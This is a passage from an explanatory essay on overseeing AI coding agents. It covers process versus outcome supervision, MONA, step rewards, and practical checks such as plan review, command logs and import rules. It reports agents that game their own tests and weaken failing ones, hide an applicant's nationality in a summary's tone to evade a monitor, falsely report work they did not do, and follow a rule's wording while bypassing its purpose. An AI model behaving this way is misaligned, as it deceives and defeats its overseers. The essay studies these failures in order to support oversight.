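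Even if all three premises hold, judging steps narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A developer could approve twenty special cases one at a time and end up with a cancellation function that nobody can safely change. In its essay, Ought goes further and hopes to avoid relying on outcomes at all, since nobody can game an unused measure. That would go too far for software, because even a well-planned refund function is useless if the money never arrives. The developer needs the tests too.

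### Evidence from mathematics

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task, using a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In the most outcome-based version, the model learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer, while in the main process-based version it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

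Each model then attempted every test problem 96 times. The final answer was either the most common one or the winner of a vote weighted by scores from a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions. The table gives the share of final answers that were wrong and the share of correct answers whose reasoning contained a mistake.

| Supervision | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answer | Right answer, faulty reasoning |
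|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of supervision produced similar final answers, but outcome supervision led to more faulty reasoning. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days. It correctly found six a day, wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave the right answer, 12.

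Human raters judged the reasoning on 200 problems per model, and they often disagreed. The 19.8% figure is an average across raters. It would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw one, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

One result from Uesato and colleagues complicates the case for judging steps. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right agreed with people's labels of individual steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained the outcome-based model against this reward model, the rate of faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The study's lowest rate, 3.4%, also came from training against an outcome-supervised reward model, starting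 from a model that had imitated human solutions. Using a reward model trained on people's step labels instead gave 3.8%, so the step labels brought no measurable improvement there.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for process supervision on MATH, a set of harder problems. They trained a reward model based on GPT-4 with about 800,000 labels for individual steps, taken from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most solutions they stopped at the first mistake. The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these to score the whole solution:

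*score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

A process-supervised reward model, choosing among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. An outcome-supervised reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process-supervised model chose correctly 72.9% of the time, versus 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for the most common answer.

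The training data for the two large reward models differed in size and selection. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds of reward model trained on the same solutions, with labels from the large process-supervised model instead of people. Process supervision did better at every amount of data they tested. They think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers because that study used far fewer step labels.

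Lightman and colleagues did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their experiment shows that judging individual steps helps in choosing among finished solutions, which is closer to oversight than to training. The models in both studies are also several generations old.

### Why software may be different

In mathematics, a mistake in the reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also discourages most bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome supervision to diverge more in other fields, where undesirable behaviour can improve the measured result. Software is one of those fields, because bypassing the booking layer can make the tests easier to pass. Process supervision is therefore more useful in software than in mathematics. But a reward model trained only on outcomes, which worked as an easier substitute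 for process supervision in mathematics, could learn to favour the shortcut.

A step in a program is also harder to judge than a line of algebra. Anyone who has followed a solution can check whether 5x = 6x − 14 follows from 5x = 2(3x − 7). To judge whether a page should contain a database query, a labeller needs to know the repository, its conventions and perhaps why the clinic wants the page. Lightman and colleagues also gave their labellers the correct final answers, but for a design there is no equivalent to give them.

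Agents also take many more steps, so multiplying the probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues did, would give almost any long session a low score. That score would be misleading, because a good programmer often tries something, sees it fail and undoes it. The first wrong line in a written proof spoils what follows, but a wrong guess that a coding agent tests and discards may be a sign of care.

### Step rewards for coding agents

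One of the main uses of reinforcement learning for software agents is to reward test results and other checkable outcomes, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Several projects from 2026 also reward intermediate steps.

*SWE-Shepherd* (2026) starts from records of agents working on SWE-bench problems. It scores each action by its estimated contribution to solving the problem, then trains a small reward model to predict those scores. On SWE-bench Verified, guidance from the reward model reduced the number of steps agents took, but the step rewards didn't always match success on the whole task.

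*SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards progress towards two milestones: finding the files that matter and fixing the tests that the original code failed. In outline, with *a* and *b* as weights:

*potential = a × (progress in finding relevant files) + b × (progress in fixing target tests)*

*step reward = potential after the step − potential before it*

The first part keeps its highest value so far, so an agent can't collect more reward by opening the same file repeatedly.

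These rewards show more about where a run went wrong than a single pass or fail does, but not much more about the design. The step rewards over a run add up to the final potential minus the starting one, because the intermediate terms cancel. An agent that reads the booking layer's code and then bypasses it gets the same total as one that uses it, provided both pass the same tests. Reading the layer might make an agent more likely to use it, but the reward doesn't require it to.

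A rubric, or written list of criteria, could include the design directly. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses rubrics in its process reward models. A rubric for the clinic might include the criterion "extends the booking layer instead of querying the database elsewhere". A person or model would have to write that criterion and apply it correctly. If the criterion covered only the finished code, applying it would again mean judging a result.

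### MONA and the agent that writes its own tests

Rewarding steps doesn't necessarily stop an agent from setting up an easy success for itself later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose each action for the reward it brings now plus the rewards expected to follow:

*ordinary training: maximise r₁ + expected (r₂ + r₃ + … )*

An agent that writes its own tests can therefore earn more by writing easy ones. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, cuts this connection. Its name describes a short-sighted agent trained by a far-sighted overseer, and training works as follows:

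1. The agent takes a step, such as writing tests.
2. An overseer scores the step, including a prediction of how useful it will be for the rest of the task.
3. Training reinforces the step according to that score alone.
4. The agent takes the next step, and the reward for that one has no effect on how training treats the first.

*MONA: maximise (immediate reward + the overseer's approval)*

The overseer must not base its approval of an agent's step on the step's actual results. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that seem sensible to the overseer beforehand.

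Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on small Python problems, such as deciding whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. The agent first wrote ten tests. Another copy of the model scored them for validity and correctness, but the researchers deliberately left out how well the tests covered the problem. The agent then wrote the code, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the code passed. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

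Suppose an agent can write either thorough tests, which its code passes 70% of the time, or ten easy tests with the same correct answer, which its code always passes. Both sets are valid and correct, so both earn the full 0.1:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Expected reward for the code | Total under ordinary training | What MONA counts for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
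| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The pass rates here are invented, but the experiment's results went in the same direction. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests whose answers were all the same, then wrote poor code that passed them. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on separate tests it hadn't written. The agent trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests, although both agents had the same judge and the same scores to learn from. The pattern held across ten repetitions of each method.

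This is a simplified version of a real problem, since coding agents often write both the code and its tests. But each attempt had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. They say this probably affected how the model learned.

MONA also does not prevent many of the departures at the clinic, because they need only one step. If the overseer approves a page without noticing its direct database query, training reinforces the query. Similarly, the agent in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment could write code that stores the expected answer to each test. They argue that an exploit within one step is usually easier to detect than one spread over several. That is probably true of stored answers, but less clearly true of a database query that returns the right rows.

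In another MONA experiment, an agent summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. Knowing the nationality would increase its reward, and under ordinary training it learned to encode the nationality in the summary's tone. MONA prevented this when a model judged the summary itself. The hidden signals returned when approval was instead based on the result after a fixed copy of the agent finished the task. Test results after each step, as in *SWE-MILE*, are also observed consequences, so using them as the approval would break MONA's main rule.

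### What the overseer's judgement costs

An agent trained with MONA learns only strategies that its overseer can recognise as good. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would rarely, if ever, produce such a move. They prove that the agent would lose no performance if its overseer had perfect foresight, so the loss comes from the limits of the overseer's understanding. For now, they recommend closer monitoring for exploits and don't advise training current systems with MONA.

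A developer can make the same mistake when checking plans. The agent might propose having the database refuse overlapping appointments, which is safer than checking for them in the code when two owners book at once. A developer who has never used that feature may reject the plan as needlessly clever. The agent could explain its reasons, and often should. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that in training, explanations give the agent another way to win approval it doesn't deserve.

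Judging steps also takes a lot of human work. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels to get 800,000 usable ones. Uesato and colleagues used school problems, yet they dropped about 20% of their annotations because the annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. Their outcome-based method needed only the final number for each problem, while the human solutions ran to hundreds of words or symbols. Choosing which solutions to label can reduce the work. Lightman and colleagues estimated that labeling mainly convincing wrong answers made each label about 2.6 times as useful. A company could also use AI judges, though those in SWE-Shield sometimes disagreed with human experts.

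Competition also pushes companies toward training on outcomes. Ought concedes that training a whole system on its final score will nearly always improve that score, and that this approach displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. But in experiments by Lightman and colleagues, process supervision gave better results as well as more understandable reasoning. If the same held for software, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt process supervision, though the evidence comes only from mathematics and a few science exams.

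### When outcomes are enough to learn from

Lightman and colleagues attribute their results to credit assignment, or working out which step caused a failure. A step label locates the mistake, which the model would otherwise have to infer from a wrong final answer. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this advantage can be smaller than it appears.

Their theorem concerns learning from a fixed collection of past runs in which only the total reward is known. A simple method looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, much as a shopper with enough receipts could work out the price of each item. With *H* steps per run and *N* runs, the error in estimating how well a new way of working would score is at most a constant times:

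*H^1.5 × √(C × log(M ÷ δ) ÷ N)*

*M* is the number of possible reward rules under consideration, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. *C* measures coverage and is large if the new way of working often involves actions that were rare in the past runs. If the runs are twice as long, keeping the same guarantee takes eight times as many of them. This growth is steep, but slower than the exponential growth researchers had feared.

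The result depends on several assumptions, including that the right reward rule is among those considered and that the past runs include enough of the relevant actions. If earlier agents hardly ever extended the booking layer, their records contain little evidence of what happens when an agent does. Coverage is a particular problem for language models when each situation includes all the text so far, as it does for a coding agent with a growing transcript. Jia and colleagues note, in discussing one training method, that covering individual actions then becomes as hard as covering whole runs.

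For the clinic, the theorem's most important assumption is that the total equals the sum of the true step rewards. If the tests ignore the booking layer, the total leaves out the reward for using it, and more test results won't teach an agent to use it. So the theorem weakens the claim that step labels are needed to find mistakes, but not the claim that outcomes omit part of the design.

A second result in the same paper applies to step rewards computed from outcomes. A common method estimates how much each action improves the expected final result, compared with what the agent would normally do. Jia and colleagues prove that training on exact values of this improvement leads to the same best behaviour as training on the final result. Such rewards may speed up learning, but they also omit whatever the final result omits.

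Some theoretical results favour feedback on each step over feedback on outcomes as a source of information. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that collect new experience as they learn. It gives an efficient method for learning from total rewards under certain conditions, but also proves that learning from outcomes can be exponentially less efficient than learning from feedback on each step.

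### Rewards for written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Supervising an agent's process by rewarding reasoning that respects the design can make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to write only what the grader rewards. The developer might then no longer see where the agent considers the booking layer and decides to skip it.

Companies can also do this unintentionally. In some of the training of recent OpenAI models, AI graders whose scores affected the reward could read the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's own analysis of the consequences.

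The loan experiment shows that reasoning can become misleading even when the grader isn't the cause. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but in one run Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning it. The agent still hid the information in the tone of its summary. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

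A company can judge an agent's process without rewarding its reasoning. It could reward the choice of files, commands and edits, and keep the written reasoning for people who investigate problems. The record of those actions is also harder to fake, because the harness produces it. An agent can write that it tested a refund against the provider's trial system, but if it never sent the request, the request won't appear in the log of tool calls.

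## Supervising a coding agent's process in practice

The clinic's developer can read the agent's plan before a run, stop it partway and search the log of its commands afterwards. Each of these takes time, exposes some departures better than others, and can mislead anyone who relies on it alone.

### Before the run

The cheapest time to catch a departure is before the agent writes any code. Suppose the developer asks for a page for booking video consultations and wants to approve a plan first. The agent replies:

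1. Read each vet's appointments from the database and work out the free times.
2. Show the free times on a new page.
3. Save the booking with the pet's name.
4. Write tests.

The developer can object to step 1, which bypasses the booking layer, and step 3, which saves the pet's name instead of its record number. Tests would probably have missed both problems. Reading the plan takes a few minutes, although the agent can't start until somebody approves it.

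A plan step such as "Work out the free times" is too vague to show whether the agent will call the existing availability function or write a second one. The developer can ask for a plan that names the files to change, the existing functions to reuse, and any new packages or tables. The agent may still abandon an approved plan when a step goes wrong, so somebody has to check the result.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a tool that moves each feature through fixed phases and blocks the next phase until its conditions are met. An ordinary program enforces the order, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent remembering an instruction. Madatha confirmed that the tool blocks violations planted to test it, but has no data yet on whether using it leads to better software.

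A plan is easier to judge if the team has recorded its earlier design decisions, and the reasons for them, in short notes called architecture decision records. One for the clinic might read "Each booking keeps a copy of the price, so that old invoices don't change when prices rise." With that note, neither the agent nor a reviewer would mistake the copy for needless duplication. Writing the note takes five minutes, but somebody has to update it when the decision changes. Teams often leave out the reason, which helps with cases nobody foresaw. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular GitHub projects in which 74% of the instructions written for agents gave no reason.

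### During the run

At a checkpoint, the agent stops after finishing a small piece of work and waits for someone to look at it. Checkpoints are best at exposing choices that later work will build on, such as the shape of the data. But twelve five-minute stops take an hour of the developer's time, and by the eighth the developer may be approving without reading. Checkpoints also do little against problems that build up gradually, like the cancellation function's special cases. The clinic's developer might ask for only two stops, one after the agent has defined the tables and one before it works on payments.

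A program can also trigger a checkpoint when the agent gets stuck. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*, had agents repeatedly rebuild the server side of a project-management application from empty folders, with automatic checks on each version. If the number of violations doesn't fall for three rounds of repairs in a row, the process halts and passes the problem to a person. This requires no human attention while the work is going well, but it can't detect an agent that builds the wrong thing without getting stuck.

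The developer can also ask the agent to keep a deviation log, a file in which it records each departure when it makes it. An entry might look like this:

```text
Instruction:  no new packages
Did instead:  added a package for formatting dates
Reason:       the existing one can't print Welsh month names
Affects:      licence, security updates
```

The log is a file, so it survives compaction. Reading it takes a minute or two, unless the agent fills it with trivia. Its main weakness is that it contains only the departures the agent recognised and chose to write down. Madatha's tool has a similar limit, because it links each requirement to its files and tests only if the agent runs the command that records the link.

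An empty log is therefore weak evidence that the agent followed the design, but the developer can check the log against a more complete record, such as the lock file. If the lock file contains a new package that the log doesn't mention, the log is unreliable, and the developer should look more carefully for departures that are harder to detect than an added package.

### After the run

The before-and-after comparison that exposes new packages in the lock file also works for the database schema, the definitions of its tables:

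```diff
 CREATE TABLE bookings (
-    pet_id     integer REFERENCES pets,
+    pet_name   text,
     starts_at  timestamptz
 );
```

The minus sign marks a line the agent removed, and the plus sign marks a line it added. The agent has replaced the link to the pet's record with free text. Reading the comparison takes about five minutes, but a schema shows only where data can go, not whether the code stores it there. If the agent had kept the `pet_id` column but never filled it, the comparison would be empty.

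The record of commands can expose false claims and actions that leave no trace in the code. Reading a long session in full could take hours, so searching for something specific is better. If the agent reports a successful trial refund, the developer can search for the provider's trial address to check that the agent contacted it. Searching for edits to the test folder is also worthwhile, because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it.

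The record can still mislead, because one command may start a script that performs many actions. Somebody could also alter the record afterwards. Madatha's tool makes this easier to detect by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the code in the next entry no longer matches.

### "Agentic entropy"

Some researchers want to record the agent's reasons as well as its commands. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) introduces the term "agentic entropy" for a growing divergence between what agents do and the intended architecture. This is close to drift, but the paper adds that as agents change a system faster than its developers can follow, the developers understand it less and miss more of the later departures.

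The paper proposes a system in which a person writes the design rules in a form that a program can read. The system records the agent's reasoning and tool calls and draws them as a graph that flags any step that conflicts with a rule. In the paper's example, a user asks for a faster product catalogue. The agent adds a cache of ready-made answers and fills it by querying the database from a part of the program that should go through a data-access layer. The code passes its tests and runs faster, but the graph flags the agent's recorded plan to query the database directly "for lower latency".

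The paper reports no experiment, so its example shows only how the system should work. The example also overstates the case for recorded reasoning. The paper argues that the changed lines would look harmless to a reviewer because they show only a new import and a query. But a program that knew the rule could find that import in the finished code without any record of the agent's reasoning. The reasoning would explain why the agent added the import, and might reveal the violation sooner, provided the agent wrote down its real plan.

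The most useful part of the proposal, which needs no new software, is that reviewers should be able to reconstruct the main steps of the agent's work themselves. According to the paper, if they can't, that is a warning that they no longer understand the system well enough to oversee it.

### From a model of the design to an import rule

Structural checks on finished code are much older than coding agents. In a 2001 article, Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan described reflexion models. According to Ghimire and Damian, these show where a system's source code agrees with a high-level model of the system and where it differs. For the clinic, the high-level model could be a drawing of four boxes, with arrows from the web pages to the booking layer and from the booking layer to the database and the payment provider. The developer lists which folders belong to each box, and a program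 draws arrows for the connections it finds in the code.

If a diagram of the code has an arrow from the web pages to the database, the agent has bypassed the booking layer. A missing arrow can be just as informative. The agent's first refund function never contacted the payment provider, so the developer's drawing would have an arrow between the two that might be missing from the diagram of the code.

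An import rule takes one arrow from such a model and forbids it. It can't report a connection that is missing, but it is much quicker to write. Suppose the clinic's code is in a folder called `clinic`, and a module called `database` holds the connection. The rule is "Only code in `clinic/booking` may import `database`", and this program checks it:

```python
import ast, sys
from pathlib import Path

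broken = False
for path in Path("clinic").rglob("*.py"):
    if path.parts[1] == "booking":
        continue
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            names = [item.name for item in node.names]
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            names = [node.module]
        else:
            continue
        if "database" in names:
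            print(f"{path}:{node.lineno}: only clinic/booking may import database")
            broken = True
sys.exit(broken)
```

It goes through every Python file outside the booking folder and looks at the import statements. For the page of upcoming appointments that queries the database directly, it prints the file, the line and the rule:

```text
clinic/pages/upcoming.py:3: only clinic/booking may import database
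```

All 40 of the service's tests would still pass. The program takes perhaps half an hour to write and a second to run, so the developer can run it on every change in continuous integration.

Import checks can raise false alarms and miss real violations. Ghimire and Damian's checker flagged 51 of their 184 rules as already broken when written, but human review confirmed only 33. Some of the false alarms came from exceptions the team had recorded elsewhere. Of 40 rules the checker had passed, 5 were broken.

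Developers also have to fix the violations that a check correctly reports. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which, four months after violations were reported, teams had removed fewer than half of them, and architects often changed the architecture model to match the code. In another case they cite, the check ran in continuous integration, and the team fixed violations before each release. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a new violation is easier to fix before other code depends on it.

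### When a rule passes but the design doesn't hold

Once a program enforces the clinic's rule, the rule becomes one more outcome check. It judges finished code, and an agent that keeps editing until everything is green will treat it like any failing test. One way to satisfy it is to add this function to the booking folder:

```python
def run_sql(text, *values):
    return database.query(text, *values)
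```

The page of upcoming appointments can now send its own query through `run_sql`. It no longer imports `database`, so the check passes, but its query would miss any condition that the developer later adds to the booking layer's queries. The agent has followed the rule's wording but not its purpose, perhaps without intending to get around it.

A check can also stop working unnoticed. If someone moves the code from `clinic` to `src/clinic`, the program above finds no files, prints nothing and reports success. Chen and Cheng found failures of this kind when they audited their own project. Some checks passed only because the set of files they scanned had shrunk. Automated scripts still enforced rules the team had retired, and some documents gave outdated counts of the rules.

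They also describe a "false-green" condition, in which the code matches a specification or rule that no longer matches what people need. This can happen even when the checker works perfectly. For example, if the clinic moved its medical notes to a separate database, the import rule would still cover the old connection but not the new one.

Chen and Cheng have several remedies for checks that don't work properly. They keep a deliberately bad example for each rule and confirm that the rule still catches it. They also confirm that a real run reaches the files it should scan, and they count a skipped check as not passed. If a check wrongly rejects good code, they correct the check and leave the code alone. The agent may draft a change to a rule, but only a person may approve it. The clinic's developer could copy most of this with little effort by keeping one page that breaks the rule and making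 the checking program fail if it finds no files. A person still has to compare the rule with what the clinic now needs, because no program has access to those needs.

The full system takes a lot of work to build. The application's server code is about 24,000 lines long, while the specifications take up about 40,000 lines and the scripts and their tests about 130,000. Chen and Cheng report that written guidance alone had not stopped the same violations from recurring, and that automatic checks then caught them. But they studied only one project, their own, without a controlled comparison, and the same person made most of the rules and supplied the knowledge of the application's subject. For a veterinary clinic, three or four well-chosen rules would be more sensible.

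### Rules that need judgement

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a tool that turns the instructions in a project's context file into checks. A language model sorts the instructions into four kinds, and the tool handles each differently. Sharma tested the tool on 12 Python projects.

| Kind of rule | Example at the clinic | How the tool checks it | Checks generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never run a script on the live database | Intercepts the command before it runs | 296 |
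| Source code | Never create a time without a time zone | Searches the code for the pattern | 241 |
| Architecture that a program can check | Pages may not import the database module | Examines which files import which | 158 |
| Architecture that needs judgement | Never use another module's private data to change how it behaves | Asks a language model, which can only warn | 93 |

Command rules apply to what the agent does, while the other three kinds apply to the code it writes. A program can decide 695 of the 788 checks, or 88%, but the share is probably lower in ordinary projects. The 12 projects had no context files at the time of the tasks, so Sharma had a language model write them from contributor guides and the settings of existing tools, a method that favours rules a program can check. In real context files, Ghimire and Damian could check only 176 of the 357 sentences that stated a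 dependency rule, partly because others named parts of the system that didn't correspond to any folder.

Sharma then gave an agent running GPT-5.2 300 programming tasks under three conditions:

| Feedback during the work | Patches with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the context file | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Comments from a second language model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Reports from ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

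With ContextCov, agents solved slightly more tasks, so the rules didn't prevent them from producing working software. The compliance percentages in the first column are harder to interpret because Sharma scored them using the same checks that had given the agent its feedback. The increase from 67.0% to 88.3% shows that agents fix what a check reports, but not that they followed the rules more faithfully where the checks were wrong or incomplete. A separate language model, asked to review the final patches, found no fault in 30.1% of those written with ContextCov and 29.2% of those written without feedback. Sharma suggests that this model may have flagged other things, but its reviews show no sign of a wider improvement.

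The 50.3% is also doubtful because the paper gives the same count (151 of 300 patches) and the same average number of violations (1.01) for both ContextCov's checks and the reviewing model's opinion of those patches. That could be a coincidence, but one set of figures may have ended up in both places. The claim that a second model's comments made compliance worse needs confirmation.

The checks also raise false alarms. Human annotators agreed with 82.8% of a sample of 384 alarms about existing code, so about one in six was wrong. ContextCov is designed to apply unclear rules strictly, because a developer can correct a false alarm but won't see a violation that the tool missed. At the clinic, this strictness would be reasonable for commands that touch live data, but tiresome for naming conventions.

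A language model may be the only automatic way to check the rules that need judgement. Ghimire and Damian cite work by Su and colleagues, who found that language models detect violations of recorded design decisions well when the decision is visible in the code. A model's opinion would therefore be much less useful on a rule like "Keep the service simple enough for one part-time developer" than on "Store data in PostgreSQL". Chen and Cheng keep their own language-model review advisory because nobody can tell whether a repair worked if the same code can pass one day and fail the next. The developer can use such a review to find places to look, as long as they don't treat a lack of warnings as approval.

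### Whether written rules help the agent

A written rule can also help before any check runs, if the agent reads and follows it. Findings on context files look contradictory. According to Ghimire and Damian's survey, one study found that AGENTS.md files made agents faster and their output shorter, while other controlled studies found little or no improvement in task success and higher costs. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents follow explicit instructions well but that repository overviews don't help. Cervantes and colleagues found that an architecture document made a model's code match the intended design more closely.

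These results measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. An instruction to use the booking layer may not increase the number of tasks an agent solves, and the extra reading makes each task more expensive, but the developer wrote the instruction to protect the design, which the tests don't measure. An overview of the folders adds little because the agent can list them itself, whereas a prohibition may not appear anywhere in the code.

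Context files seem to be most accurate in their least helpful parts. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. The dependency rules in context files were much less reliable, because the code broke so many of them from the start. A developer can reduce the confusion by marking a broken rule as a goal and listing the code that doesn't follow it yet.

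Ghimire and Damian also looked at whether agents break these rules more often than people. They examined 7,480 commits that changed code covered by a rule:

| | With traces of an agent | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Commits that broke a rule | 5 | 9 |
| Rate | 0.29% | 0.16% |

The agents' violation rate is 1.8 times as high, but 14 violations are too few to tell whether the difference is real. When Ghimire and Damian compared commits within the same projects, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 10.2, which is consistent with both no difference and a very large one. They estimate that a firm answer would require about 54,000 commits. Some of the "other" commits probably involved agents too, which would make the groups look more alike.

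Both rates are low, which is mildly encouraging for written rules. But these rules mostly forbid certain imports, and a commit can follow them while still duplicating logic or changing what a layer does. When the rules were more detailed, as in SWE-Shield, agents broke them far more often, even after seeing them.

### How much people can review

Approving plans and investigating alarms require a person's attention, and agents produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company before and after a "2x mandate" on AI-assisted work. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The study concludes that the company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review, not by reviewing faster.

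Unreviewed work could have risen more than the fall in the share of pull requests reviewed suggests. If the number of pull requests had doubled from 100 to 200, reviewers would have looked at 136 instead of 89, but the number nobody looked at would have risen from 11 to 64.

When people reviewed AI-written changes, they seem to have scrutinized them. After the mandate, these changes received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging, after controlling for the author, the month and the size of the change. They were also larger, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41. These figures come from one company, which may have steered its simplest changes away from human reviewers, leaving the harder ones in the sample.

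Studies of public projects differ on how often people review AI-assisted code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the repositories it examined, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and that the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers who didn't own the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Protecting a design requires the opposite, because people from outside a project are the least likely to know its unwritten conventions.

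Many reviewers now use AI to cope. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used it to understand pull requests and 25% to decide which changes deserved their attention. Both uses can save time, but the reviewer's model may miss the same things as the coding agent. If a summary of the clinic's new page leaves out the database query, the reviewer will probably never open the file that contains it. Running the structural checks before asking for the summary reduces this risk, because the checks don't depend on either model noticing the problem.

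### One hour with the clinic's delivery

The agent has returned the clinic's booking service with 40 passing tests and a report that everything is complete. The code is about 2,000 lines long, and the developer has an hour to review it. At a careful 400 lines an hour, reading all of it would take five, so the developer has to choose. A rough way to compare the options is:

*value per minute = chance of the departure × chance of finding it × cost of missing it ÷ minutes needed*

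Suppose there is a 10% chance that refunds don't work, and missing the fault would cost the clinic £3,000. A 15-minute trial refund would almost certainly reveal it, so that check is worth about £19 a minute. Reading code at random for ten minutes covers about 3% of the service. If there is a 20% chance that the service contains a duplicated rule that would cost £500 to sort out later, random reading is worth about 30p a minute as a way to find it. These figures are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong for random reading to be worth more per minute than the trial refund.

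The developer plans the hour like this:

| Minutes | What the developer does | What turns up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Runs the import rule and compares the lock file | A page that queries the database directly, and a new package for formatting dates |
| 10 | Looks for code and tests for each of the ten requirements | Nothing for bank transfer refunds or for texts that can't be delivered |
| 10 | Reads the table definitions | Bookings store the pet's name as text |
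| 15 | Pays for a visit in the provider's trial system, cancels it and looks up the payment | No refund |
| 5 | Runs a test with a patient in Vancouver | The reminder is due in the middle of the night |
| 5 | Searches the commands for the live database, edits to tests and the refund that the agent says it tried | No request to the provider |
| 10 | Reads the code that handles cancellations | A line that logs refund errors where nobody looks |

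The developer runs the automatic checks first because they take the least time and their results can change the rest of the plan. If the deviation log is empty, the developer already has reason to distrust it because the agent didn't report the package. The developer takes the requirements from the original request, much as Anthropic fixed the features at the start of its long-running projects. The developer leaves the last ten minutes unplanned and spends them on cancellations because the refund failed.

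The developer doesn't have to finish the full hour of checks. If they find after 25 minutes that bookings store the wrong thing about each pet, they can return the work then, because the fix will change much of the code that the remaining checks would examine. If someone is waiting to use the service, though, it may be better to finish the checks and send back every problem at once.

Some departures would probably go unnoticed, such as a public server that still uses the fake payment provider, or a second copy of the availability rule. Preventing the second copy is easier than finding it. The supervisor can ask the agent to say, in its plan for the next page, which function it will use to check availability.
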